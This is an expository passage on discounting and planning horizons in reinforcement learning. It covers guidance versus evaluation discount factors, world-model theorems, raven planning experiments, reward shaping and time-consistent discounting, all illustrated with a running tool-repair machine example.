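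Forecast errors grow faster in some situations than in others. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) studied a vehicle that approaches a target and then lines up with it, and found that prediction error depended on both the distance ahead and the stage of the manoeuvre. A correction that improved forecasts on average did not improve them at every stage. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) addresses uneven error growth by setting a separate planning horizon for each state, based on how much error the model accumulates around it. The agent learns these error totals by temporal-difference updates, and in the experiments this method made policy learning more efficient. A single γ, by contrast, shortens the horizon equally in well-known and unfamiliar states.

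Some forecast error comes from an agent mispredicting its own behaviour. The value of repairing a tool now depends partly on whether the agent will repair it again later, so a machine that wrongly expects to skip the next repair will misjudge this one. People seem to have trouble with this too. University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty in which most participants could not anticipate their own later choices and use this to decide better now.

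Even a perfect forecast stops being useful at some distance. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) measures how far ahead a battery operator with perfect information can plan before looking further adds no profit. For the undiscounted tool-repair machine, that distance is six steps, as found earlier. The study treats the best horizon under uncertainty as a separate quantity, because an inaccurate forecast may mislead where an accurate one would help.

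### Planning with a smaller discount factor than the true one

If distant forecasts are unreliable, an agent may do better by giving them less weight than its owner would. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) made this idea precise in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. The *evaluation factor* is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The agent plans with the *guidance factor*, which the designer can set to any value.

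Their agents estimated a world model from data and then planned as if it were exactly right. The team generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each, and evaluated every policy with a discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. With little data, planning with a smaller discount factor, called the guidance factor, gave better policies than planning with 0.99, even when the policies were evaluated at 0.99. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65.

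Jiang and colleagues attribute this to *overfitting*, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. With γ = 0 and known rewards, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal, so errors in the predicted next states do no harm. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of predictions. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number can grow to 256 or more of the 1,024 possible policies. With more policies to choose from, the planner has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

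They also prove an upper limit on the loss, which has two parts. If no reward is larger than M, the first part is

M × (evaluation factor - γ) / [ (1 - evaluation factor)(1 - γ) ],

where γ is the guidance factor. This is the possible cost of looking less far ahead than the owner wants, and it falls to zero as γ approaches the evaluation factor. The second part is the possible cost of errors in the model. It shrinks with the square root of the amount of data but grows with 1/(1 - γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. It also grows with the number of policies that could be optimal. The limit is therefore lowest at some intermediate γ, which moves up as data accumulate.

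In practice, the limit is very loose. With an evaluation factor of 0.99 and a guidance factor of 0.9, the first part alone allows a loss of 90M, although no policy can return more than 100M. Only the experiments can support a particular choice of γ, and their random problems may have favoured short horizons. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so few actions had a delayed benefit, as a repair does. A tool-repair machine with a guidance factor of 0.65 would never repair its tools, however much it had learned about them.

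Another of their tests suggests that the effect does not depend on random problems. In this test, a standard task in which a robot explores a map and samples rocks, the planner had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of paths. An intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of paths rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### What a smaller discount factor does to the estimates

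Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that lowering γ in temporal-difference learning has exactly the same effect as keeping the original factor and adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and learning rate are rescaled. The penalty is the square of the estimate times

(evaluation factor - γ) / 2γ.

Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to adding a penalty with a multiplier of 0.05. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, which makes the agent less likely to act on a few lucky observations. In experiments on small grids, a lower γ reduced the error most when data were scarce, and it helped more when the data covered the states evenly.

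The need for even coverage is a weakness. The penalty applies each time the agent visits a state, so rarely visited states get little correction and unvisited states get none. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar problem for agents that plan with a world model, where a smaller γ acts like a prior belief that is strongest for the actions with the most data.

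Suppose the tool-repair machine has worked with a worn tool thousands of times but has repaired it only twice. It should be cautious about repairing, but a smaller γ applies more of the correction to working, which it already understands. Rathnam and colleagues show that lowering γ performs poorly when data are this uneven, and that setting the strength of the correction separately for each state and action can fix this problem.

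A lower γ can also serve as a form of pessimism. In *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of past data. They considered a planner that prepares for the worst of many possible worlds. In each world, the next state at every step has a probability ε of coming from some arbitrary distribution instead of the one the model predicts. They proved that this planner has the same best policy as an ordinary planner with a discount factor of (1 - ε)γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, that factor is about 0.94.

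### Seeing far enough and learning reliably

Using a small γ to limit errors can leave out rewards that matter. Nguyen and colleagues studied this conflict in a task where an agent chooses how many candidate strings a genetic algorithm generates at each step. The algorithm searches for a hidden string of bits by mutating and recombining candidates. A good run took about 67 steps for a 50-bit string and 150 steps for a 100-bit string. With γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, the agent matched a theory-derived policy on the 50-bit string but was 8% slower than that policy on the 100-bit string.

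The researchers then varied γ. They tested the original reward and a version to which they had added a negative constant, which encourages the agent to explore. For 300-bit strings, the average running time of the best learned policy, divided by the length of the string, was as follows (lower is better):

| γ | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
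| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

The policy derived from theory scored 6.30, and the best possible policy scored 5.75. Learning without discounting gave the best result with the original reward, while γ = 0.99 gave the best result with the shifted reward. Agents trained with γ = 0.99 on the shifted reward also found good policies sooner and kept them more reliably. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a large γ covers more of a long task but makes learning less stable.

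Their results support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. With the original reward, learning was steadier at γ = 1 than at 0.99. Raising γ to 1 made learning less steady only with the shifted reward, whose added constant accumulates over more steps as γ rises. The team had also tuned the size of the shift at γ = 0.99, so the loss of stability may come partly from the shift itself. A different algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, had trouble without discounting because its estimates varied too much from run to run.

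### Patient agents that look impatient

In all these cases a designer chose the smaller γ. Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* shows that an agent with no time preference can behave as if it had one because it allows for errors in its forecasts.

Suppose the agent wants to estimate the size u of a gain t steps away. It simulates the future and obtains a signal s = u + e, where e is random noise with mean zero and variance N. Before simulating, it knows that gains of this kind have mean zero and variance V. How much weight should it give the signal when estimating u?

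Let the estimate be ws, for some weight w. Its error is ws - u = (w - 1)u + we, and the average squared error is

(1 - w)²V + w²N.

This is smallest when w = V/(V + N), or 1/(1 + N/V). The agent then relies completely on a noiseless simulation and stays close to its prior expectation of zero when the simulation is very noisy.

Now suppose that the noise variance grows in proportion to distance, so that N/V = αt. The weight becomes

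w = 1/(1 + αt).

Because the noise averages out, the agent's average estimate of a gain u that is t steps away is u/(1 + αt). With α = 0.1, it values a gain ten steps away at half its true size. An observer who knew the true gains would conclude that the agent discounts the future, although it gives equal weight to every step.

For the tool-repair machine with α = 0.1, the estimated value of the ten instalments of 1 averages 6.69, so the machine would usually still choose repair. If α is above about 0.34, the average estimate falls below 4 and an undiscounted machine typically refuses. Better forecasting would make the machine more patient. Averaging four independent simulations cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which, for an original α of 0.1, raises the weight on the tenth step from 0.5 to 0.8.

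The result depends on the machine's prior expectation. If, before running any simulation, it had expected a repair to bring a gain of 1 per step, noise would not lower its average estimate. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole. Swerving would do 2 units of harm and hitting the hole would do 4, but most potholes do only 1 and she can't see this one clearly. On average she estimates the harm of hitting it at 1.3, so she drives on and hits the hole.

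Unlike in ordinary discounting, the formula's weights fall proportionally faster at first and more slowly later, which can produce the preference reversals covered in a later section. Noise would produce a constant γ only if its variance grew exponentially, an assumption the two economists call heroic. The assumption may be more plausible for a world model whose errors multiply at every step of a rollout.

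Several findings fit this account. People choose more patiently when they have had time to think, and how much someone discounts in one area of life only weakly predicts how much they discount in another. When researchers taught older workers how much delaying retirement would raise their pensions, employment among them rose by four percentage points in the following year. That experiment shows that forecasts affect patience, but the teaching may have corrected a mistaken belief rather than made the workers' forecasts less noisy.

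Ortega and Tishby (2016), in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*, reached a related result with simulated gamblers who chose between two slot machines. Differences in the complexity of the models the gamblers used to predict results produced both exponential and hyperbolic discounting. However, the study inferred the gamblers' rewards from their predictions and behaviour, so the discount functions describe how memory connects past and future more than any preference the researchers built in.

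### The chance of losing the gain

Sometimes a forecast is accurate and the future gain itself is at risk. Suppose the tool-repair machine has γ = 0.9, and before each good step there is a 10% chance that it loses the repaired tool and goes back to ordinary earnings. The gain at step k then has a probability of 0.9ᵏ of arriving, and its discount weight is also 0.9ᵏ. Its expected value today is 0.9ᵏ × 0.9ᵏ = 0.81ᵏ, so the whole repair brings

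0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81¹⁰ = 3.74.

Without the risk the figure was 5.86. The repair still costs 4, so the machine now refuses it.

A constant chance p of loss per step turns γ into (1 - p)γ. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) uses the same product for an agent that faces a fixed chance of change at each step. The pessimistic factor of Hu and colleagues has the same form, but their ε measures distrust in the planner's model, whereas p is the probability of an event in the world.

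The shortcut works only if the agent knows the risk and the risk stays constant. Suppose the machine's tool comes from either a safe supplier, whose tools never fail early, or a bad one, whose tools have a 20% chance of being lost at each step. If the two are equally likely, the chance of losing the tool before the first good step is still 10%. But the expected gain from a repair is now the average of 5.86 and 2.48, or 4.17, so the machine should repair. A tool that has survived several steps probably came from the safe supplier, and a fixed factor of 0.81 doesn't account for this.

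### Built-in or derived discounting

A designer could write a discount factor into an agent's utility function, or specify only what the owner wants and let the agent discount the future as much as its uncertainty justifies.

Derived discounting lets the agent respond when the risk changes, or reduce the risk itself. Suppose the machine can buy a guard that removes the 10% risk for one repair. If its forecast includes the risk, the guard raises the expected gain from 3.74 to 5.86, so repairing becomes worthwhile if the guard costs less than 1.86. If the designer instead puts the risk into γ and leaves it out of the forecast, the guard doesn't change the gain the machine calculates. The machine would also keep discounting at 0.81 after the owner made the workshop safe.

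Defenders of built-in discounting can reply that forecasts don't include an owner's time preference. A built-in factor also keeps total returns finite, which derived discounting might fail to do if an agent could reduce its risk towards zero.

Derived discounting also requires an agent to estimate its own uncertainty. The planners in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues treated their estimated models as exact, so they had no measure of uncertainty to derive a discount from. A smaller γ partly compensated for this omission.

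A designer who combines the two approaches can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the owner does not discount at all, and the machine's forecast already includes the 10% risk of losing the tool. The repair is worth 5.86, so the machine should make it. If a cautious designer then sets γ = 0.9 "because the future is uncertain", the value falls to 3.74 and the machine refuses a repair that its owner would want. The arithmetic is the same as for the machine that was right to refuse, but that machine's γ = 0.9 expressed its owner's preference.

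The results of Hu and colleagues fit this concern. A lower γ helped agents with no other form of pessimism when data were plentiful, and agents with other forms of pessimism when data were scarce or poor. They do not list a benefit for agents that were already pessimistic and had plentiful data. Using two corrections for uncertainty can be justified, since each may cover only part of the error, but the second needs its own justification.

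An ideal planner values information only because it leads to better choices later, but a planner with a short horizon may miss those benefits. Designers can try to compensate by rewarding the agent directly for reducing its uncertainty. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) adds a bonus for expected information, with a fixed weight derived from theory. On most of the test problems, an agent with this bonus did at least as well as one that planned for reward alone over the same horizon. In one simple problem, where mistakes carried small penalties, the agent made too many observations because the bonus exceeded the value of the information.

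Separate evaluation and guidance factors let a designer keep preference and caution apart. The evaluation factor expresses what the owner wants, known risks go into the forecast, and the guidance factor allows for errors that the forecast does not represent. Data can help choose the guidance factor but not the evaluation factor. Jiang and colleagues chose the guidance factor by cross-validation. They planned with one part of the data, tested the resulting policy on a model built from the rest, and kept the γ that scored best under the evaluation factor. This method did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every data size. They warn that a model built from a small test set can understate how random the world is, which makes a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

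## What an agent cannot do without forecasts or weight on the future

If the tool-repair machine expects no later gain from a repair, or gives later gains no weight, it counts no gain that would offset the loss of 4 from making the repair.

Suppose four machines each have a worn tool. Two correctly predict that a repair will bring ten good steps. The other two predict a reward of 1 at every later step, whatever they do now. In each pair, one machine has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ = 0. All four have correct information about the current step's reward for each action. The table shows the value each machine calculates for repairing minus the value it calculates for continuing to work.

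| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expects ten good steps | -4 + 5.86 = 1.86, so it repairs | -4, so it works on |
| Expects no change | -4, so it works on | -4, so it works on |

Only the machine with both a forecast and a positive discount factor repairs its tool. The patient machine without a forecast calculates a return of 10 for working and 6 for repairing. Raising its γ to 0.99 changes these returns to 100 and 96, but the gap is still 4 because the machine calculates the same future rewards for both actions. The machine with a forecast and γ = 0 would not repair its tool even if the benefit lasted a thousand steps.

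Neither the forecast nor the weight on the future has to be perfect. With γ = 0.9, a machine repairs if it expects at least six good steps. But if a machine lacks both, giving it only a correct forecast leaves the value it assigns to repairing at -4, and so does raising only its γ to 0.9. An engineer who tests one fix at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that neither is useful, when the machine needs both.

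The table covers a single decision by a very simple machine. Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents in general need information about what their actions lead to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that they do not, because an agent can react to what it senses and let the world serve as "its own best model".

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents good at a wide enough range of long tasks do need this information. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. It is given a goal, with no rewards or discount factor.

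A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is the *goal depth*, n. A goal can also consist of several such lists, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It has a *failure rate* of δ if its chance of achieving every goal up to depth n is at least (1 - δ) times the best possible chance for that goal. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 80% of the time.

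Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For n above 1, someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) ].

If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.1 for n = 21 and at most 0.01 for n = 2,001. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but for the same P the error is still at most 0.1 when n = 181.

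The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose each repair of a worn tool has a 70% chance of success, and otherwise leaves the tool worn. An experimenter gives the machine a goal with two options:

- repair first, and then have at most k of the next ten repairs succeed;
- work first, and then have more than k of the next ten repairs succeed.

The machine can't influence how many repairs succeed, so it should choose the likelier option, and its first action shows which one it chose. The chance that at most six repairs succeed is 35%, and the chance that at most seven succeed is 62%, so an optimal machine works first when k is 6 or less and repairs first when k is 7 or more. The experimenter subtracts a half from the switching point, 7, and divides by ten, which gives an estimate of 0.65. More repairs would give a finer estimate.

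The estimate is less precise if the machine makes mistakes. With δ = 0.5, the machine could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. Even so, with goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the estimated probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Because all the agents had learned an explicit world model and used it to plan, the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

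The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, n = 21 and δ = 0.1, the error can be ten times the probability. A machine could be good at all goals of that depth and still have almost no information about a rare breakdown.

The guarantee also depends on the agent staying competent as goals get longer. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are not optimal and whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. It proves that for any failure rate below 1, such an agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The guarantee still holds at any depth where the agent is competent, but competence at one depth does not ensure competence at greater depths.

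Lu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent may know exactly what a repair does but be wrong about parts of the world that it never relies on. Their check requires the transition's true probability as an input, so it is most useful to a tester who already understands that transition.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

At n = 1 the error formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit. Richens and colleagues cover this case in a second theorem, which concerns an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states immediately after your first action". They prove that, given only the agent's choices, each transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

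The proof uses a world in which the next state is the desired one with the same probability p, whatever the agent does. Every choice is then optimal, so any choice the agent makes is consistent with this world for any value of p. The two machines in the table that expect no change act as if their actions had no effect.

A myopic agent still knows something about the world. If it always repairs when asked to have a good tool in the next step, then repairing must be at least as likely as working to produce one. This comparison doesn't limit either probability, since both could be 1% or both 99%.

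Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much information of this kind an optimal policy contains. They imagine an observer who first considers all possible worlds equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for some reward. In a world with 11 states and two actions, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 policies that depend only on the current state. By symmetry, each is optimal in an equal share of the worlds. Learning which one is optimal therefore rules out all but 1/2,048 of the worlds, which is 11 bits of information.

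The figure is the same for every γ between 0 and 1. It is also the same for an agent that counts only the reward of the next state, as long as the agent might start in any state. A myopic policy therefore contains as much information as a patient one, but it shows which action leads to the best next state rather than the best long-run return. Both are far from a full description of this world, which requires 220 probabilities.

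A myopic agent can also have a complete world model that its choices don't reveal. The machine in the table with γ = 0 and a correct forecast makes no use of its predictions for the next ten steps. If an engineer raised its γ to 0.9, it would start repairing immediately, without learning anything new.

Similarly, the first theorem proves only that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, as Richens and colleagues point out. The agent need not use that model to plan. Someone who knew the world well could write out the right choice for every goal, and a machine that only looked up its choices in that list would pass the same test.

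### Random choices and hidden states

These results cover agents that see the current state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two options in every bet would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but the experimenter would learn nothing from its choices. An agent with a lower failure rate must favour the more likely option whenever the difference is large enough, so the experimenter can estimate the probabilities as before, although less precisely.

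The result for hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. Only its first action, which picks one of the two options, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that a penalty for taking longer might also make it false.

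In these theorems, a goal achieved after a million steps counts as much as one achieved immediately, so the agents are in effect perfectly patient. The theorems therefore do not show how accurate an agent's knowledge must be if the agent discounts the future.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that agents may also need memory when they can't see the state. The proofs require good performance only on average, not on every goal. Suppose the machine has no wear sensor and has to bet on whether the next step will yield 2. A "yes" bet wins 90% of the time if the last repair was three steps ago, but 10% of the time if it was ten steps ago. If the two cases are equally common, a machine that remembers when it last made a repair can win 90% of its bets, while one that doesn't can win only half. Nayebi adds that an agent doesn't have to distinguish between situations if its tasks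 never test the difference.

### Inherited rules

A reflex agent can make a sacrifice at the right time because its designer worked out the rule in advance. Natural selection can also produce such a rule. Many animals store food, including ravens and other members of the crow family. A young animal that buries food in its first autumn gives up a meal for a benefit months later, even though it has never experienced winter and may not expect one.

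Machines could acquire a rule in a similar way. Suppose an owner runs many machines, each of which starts with a worn tool. Some never repair it, and others repair it whenever it is worn. From time to time the owner replaces the lowest earners with copies of the highest earners. None of the machines has a forecast or a discount factor.

The outcome depends on how long the owner waits before comparing earnings. After three steps, the machines that repair have earned 1 and the others 3, so the owner scraps the repair rule. The totals are equal after five steps. After eleven steps they are 17 and 11, and the repair rule spreads. The owner uses records of past earnings instead of a forecast, and the time between comparisons determines how far ahead the machines with the surviving rule appear to plan.

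Natural selection can favour storing food for the same reason, if animals that store it are more likely to survive the winter and breed.

### Ravens and learned associations

Inherited rules can't explain preparation for a situation that an animal's ancestors never met. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath of Lund University published experiments that seemed to show ravens preparing for such a situation. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Do ravens plan for the future* (2017), they taught five hand-reared ravens to open a box of food with a stone and to use a token to get food, skills that ravens don't use in nature.

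The experimenters then showed the ravens the box without the stone and took the box away. An hour later, they offered the stone along with several distracting objects, and nearly every raven chose the stone. Newsweek Pakistan's *New study finds that ravens have skill to plan ahead* reports that when the box came back 15 minutes later, the ravens used the stone to open it with a success rate of 86%. Other tests had a delay of 17 hours. Cosmos' *Ravens can plan ahead and barter for food* reports that the ravens also gave up a small immediate reward to get a larger one later.

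In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) questioned whether such behaviour requires planning. In associative learning, an animal gradually comes to value things and actions that have led to rewards. Lind argued that researchers often rule this out as an explanation for flexible planning, even though AI programs that learn by association can beat people at chess. Stockholm University summarized his study under the title *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*.

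Association could explain why a raven chooses the stone over a small treat. Suppose the food in the box is worth 10 to the raven and the treat is worth 1. During training, the food comes one step after the stone. With γ = 0.9, temporal-difference learning raises the value of having the stone to 9. When the raven later has to choose, it takes the stone because 9 is more than 1, without needing to imagine the box coming back.

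On this account, whether the box returns after 15 minutes or 17 hours does not affect the choice, because the stone's value of 9 comes from how soon the food arrived in training. Choosing the stone would therefore not show that a raven can forecast 17 hours ahead, or that it gives much weight to a reward so far away.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting a raven watch someone destroy the box before it chooses. A raven that forecasts should then take the treat, whereas one that relies on learned values should still take the stone until experience lowers the stone's value. The reported success rates fit both explanations, so they do not establish that association produced the behaviour.

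In either case the raven has information about the future. If it learns by association, the information is in the value it gives the stone, which is the food it expects, discounted for the delay during training.

### Rewards that already include the future

A designer can also make a myopic machine repair its tool by changing its rewards. The standard method is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

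r + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s).

When an agent adds up these rewards with the same γ, nearly all the potentials cancel. The potential of each state the agent enters is added on arrival and subtracted, with the same weight, at the next step. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose the designer uses the values for γ = 0.9 as potentials, so that a worn tool has a potential of 12.71 and a newly repaired one has 17.46. With a worn tool, the new rewards are

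- for working, 1 + 0.9 × 12.71 - 12.71 = -0.27;
- for repairing, -3 + 0.9 × 17.46 - 12.71 = 0.

A machine with γ = 0 now chooses to repair, because 0 is greater than -0.27. It does not forecast beyond the current step and gives no weight to later rewards, so it belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, where every machine refused.

The proof that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply to this machine, because the shaping formula uses γ = 0.9 and the machine uses γ = 0. The designer relies on this mismatch, which lets the new rewards change the myopic machine's best policy from working to repairing.

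The designer had to know how long repairs last, how much reward a good step brings and how much to discount it before calculating the potentials. An overseer who approves steps based on where they are likely to lead provides a similar reward. If the reward for a good step later falls from 2 to 1.2, a repair brings a discounted gain of only 1.17 and is no longer worthwhile. But the rewards for a worn tool are still -0.27 and 0, so the machine keeps repairing, just as a machine with a fixed rule would.

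### Crossing a bad patch by luck

An agent can also take a loss that later brings a gain purely by chance. A machine that tossed a coin at every step to choose between working and repairing would make many repairs, but almost all of them would be on tools that were still good. It would earn about -0.5 per step on average, compared with 1 for a machine that never repairs and 1.55 for one that repairs only worn tools.

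Acting at random is also less likely to succeed when an agent must go through more steps without reward. If a repair took ten such steps in a row, an agent that tossed a fair coin at each step to decide whether to continue would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing any given attempt.

Biologists study a similar problem in evolution, where a population may have to pass through a *fitness valley*, a series of harmful changes that lie between it and something better. Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, represented a population by a single string of bits that occasionally mutates. If a mutation changes the string's fitness by Δ, it takes over the population with probability

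(1 - e^(-2βΔ)) / (1 - e^(-2NβΔ)),

where N is the population size and β is the strength of selection. This probability is above zero even for harmful mutations. With β = 0.1, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 takes over a population of 10 about once in 29 times. In a population of 100, it does so about once in 2 billion times.

Paixão and colleagues compared this model with a simple algorithm that never accepts a worse string. The algorithm can cross a valley only by making all the necessary changes in a single mutation. For a string of L bits and a valley d changes wide, this takes time proportional to L^d. For wide valleys, the population model was faster by a factor that grows exponentially with d. They call this a moderate advantage because the population model's time still rises steeply with the width of the valley.

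A population that accepts losses more readily may cross a valley sooner, but it is also more likely to lose the improvements it has already found. The proof of efficient progress on an easy problem with no valleys requires Nβ to be at least ½ ln(11L). For a string of 100 bits and β = 0.1, this means a population of at least 36, in which the same harmful mutation takes over only about once in 6,000 times. If Nβ is too far below this level, the time to solve even the easy problem provably grows exponentially with a power of L.

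### Where the information can be

An agent can therefore accept the right losses for later gains by chance, but not reliably. To do so regularly, it needs information about those gains and something that gives them weight. Neither has to be in a part of the agent that plans. The information can be in a world model, learned values, an inherited policy or the reward.

A critic could object that this claim is too broad to be wrong, since any successful rule could count as containing information about the future. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 has this problem. Readers usually take it to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

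The claim about information avoids this problem because it makes testable predictions. When conditions change, an agent with a world model should adapt once the model is corrected, while an agent with learned values should adapt only through new experience. An agent with an inherited rule or shaped rewards should keep behaving as before until selection or a designer replaces the rule or rewards.

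An engineer therefore can't use the discount factor alone to determine how far ahead a system looks. The machine with shaped rewards has γ = 0, but its choice to repair depends on the next ten steps and on repairs after that, because its designer included them in the reward.

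## When an agent's later choices undo its earlier plans

An agent can forecast perfectly, give the future plenty of weight and still never make a sacrifice it has planned. This can happen if the relative weights it gives to the same future dates change between today and tomorrow, so that its best plan changes even though nothing unexpected has happened. A discounting scheme is *time-consistent* if a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps fall due.

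### A preference that reverses

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting*, the same people would rather take $100 at once than wait a day for $110. *Hyperbolic discounting* reproduces this pattern. It gives a reward t days away the weight

1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 0.2 per day, the two payments have these values:

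| Time until the smaller payment | 100 on that day | 110 one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 5 days | 50 | 50 |
| None | 100 | 91.7 |

The agent at first plans to wait for the larger payment, but switches to the smaller one when that payment is less than five days away. With these weights, delaying a payment from today to tomorrow cuts its value by 17%, while delaying it from day 30 to day 31 cuts its value by less than 3%.

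An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. When the smaller payment is t days away, it compares 100γᵗ with 110γᵗ⁺¹. Dividing both by γᵗ leaves 100 and 110γ, so for any t it prefers the larger payment if γ is above 0.909 and the smaller one if γ is below that. An agent whose forecasts get noisier further into the future can reverse like a hyperbolic discounter, because the noise can make it weight its estimates hyperbolically.

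### Which weights are consistent

Samuelson had noticed that a person with a constant discount rate keeps to the original plan. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that when the weight given to a future pleasure depends on its delay, only a constant rate keeps the person to the plan. He distinguished two reasons for giving weight to a future pleasure. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is her birthday, and only the first reason changes in strength as the day approaches.

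Strotz's proof concerns a person who spreads a fixed budget over time. In the best plan, one more dollar has the same discounted value at every date, so the split between 1957 and 1958 depends on the ratio of the two years' discount weights. These are the weights for delays of one and two years when the person plans in 1956, but for delays of zero and one year when the person reconsiders in 1957. The person keeps to the 1956 split only if both pairs of weights have the same ratio. This holds at all dates only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each extra year of delay, which is exponential discounting.

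Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this result to agents whose weights can also change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They proved that the agent is consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α such that

d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

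To rule out reversals, the weights the agent uses at different times must be proportional over the steps still to come. Proportional weights are enough because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which plan is best. They are also necessary, because if the ratio of two weights changes, some pair of payments will make the agent reverse its choice. In the money example, the weight of day 31 is 0.972 times that of day 30 at the start, but only 0.833 times when day 30 arrives. The agent will reverse whenever the smaller payment is between 0.833 and 0.972 times the larger one, and here it is 100/110, or 0.909.

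Strotz's result follows if the weights, w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on, depend only on delay. At step 1 the agent gives steps 2 and 3 the weights w(1) and w(2), and at step 2 it gives them w(0) and w(1). For these two pairs to be proportional, w(2)/w(1) must equal w(1)/w(0). The same argument for later steps shows that each weight is a fixed multiple of the one before.

Weights that depend on the date or the agent's age can take many other forms. An agent that counts every reward equally up to step 1,000 of its life and ignores the rest is consistent because its cut-off is fixed, whereas an agent that always counts only the next ten steps is inconsistent because its cut-off moves.

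Another consistent scheme gives the reward at age t the weight 1/t². Relative to a reward in the present step, the ten extra instalments from a tool repair are then worth 2.92 at age 5 and 4.64 at age 10. A repair reduces the present reward by 4, so a machine with these weights loses by repairing at age 5 and gains by repairing at age 10. The machine becomes more patient as it ages, but it never overturns a plan, because the relative weight of any two future steps, such as 10 and 11, stays the same. Its first plan already leaves out repairs that come too early to be worthwhile.

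### Putting off a reward forever

To show how much damage inconsistency can do, Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards over only the present step and the next one. At each step it can either stop and collect a reward or continue and get nothing. Stopping pays 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step, the agent continues because it plans to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it also counts the 3/4 available at the third, so it continues again. The same happens at every later step, so the agent never stops and its total reward is zero.

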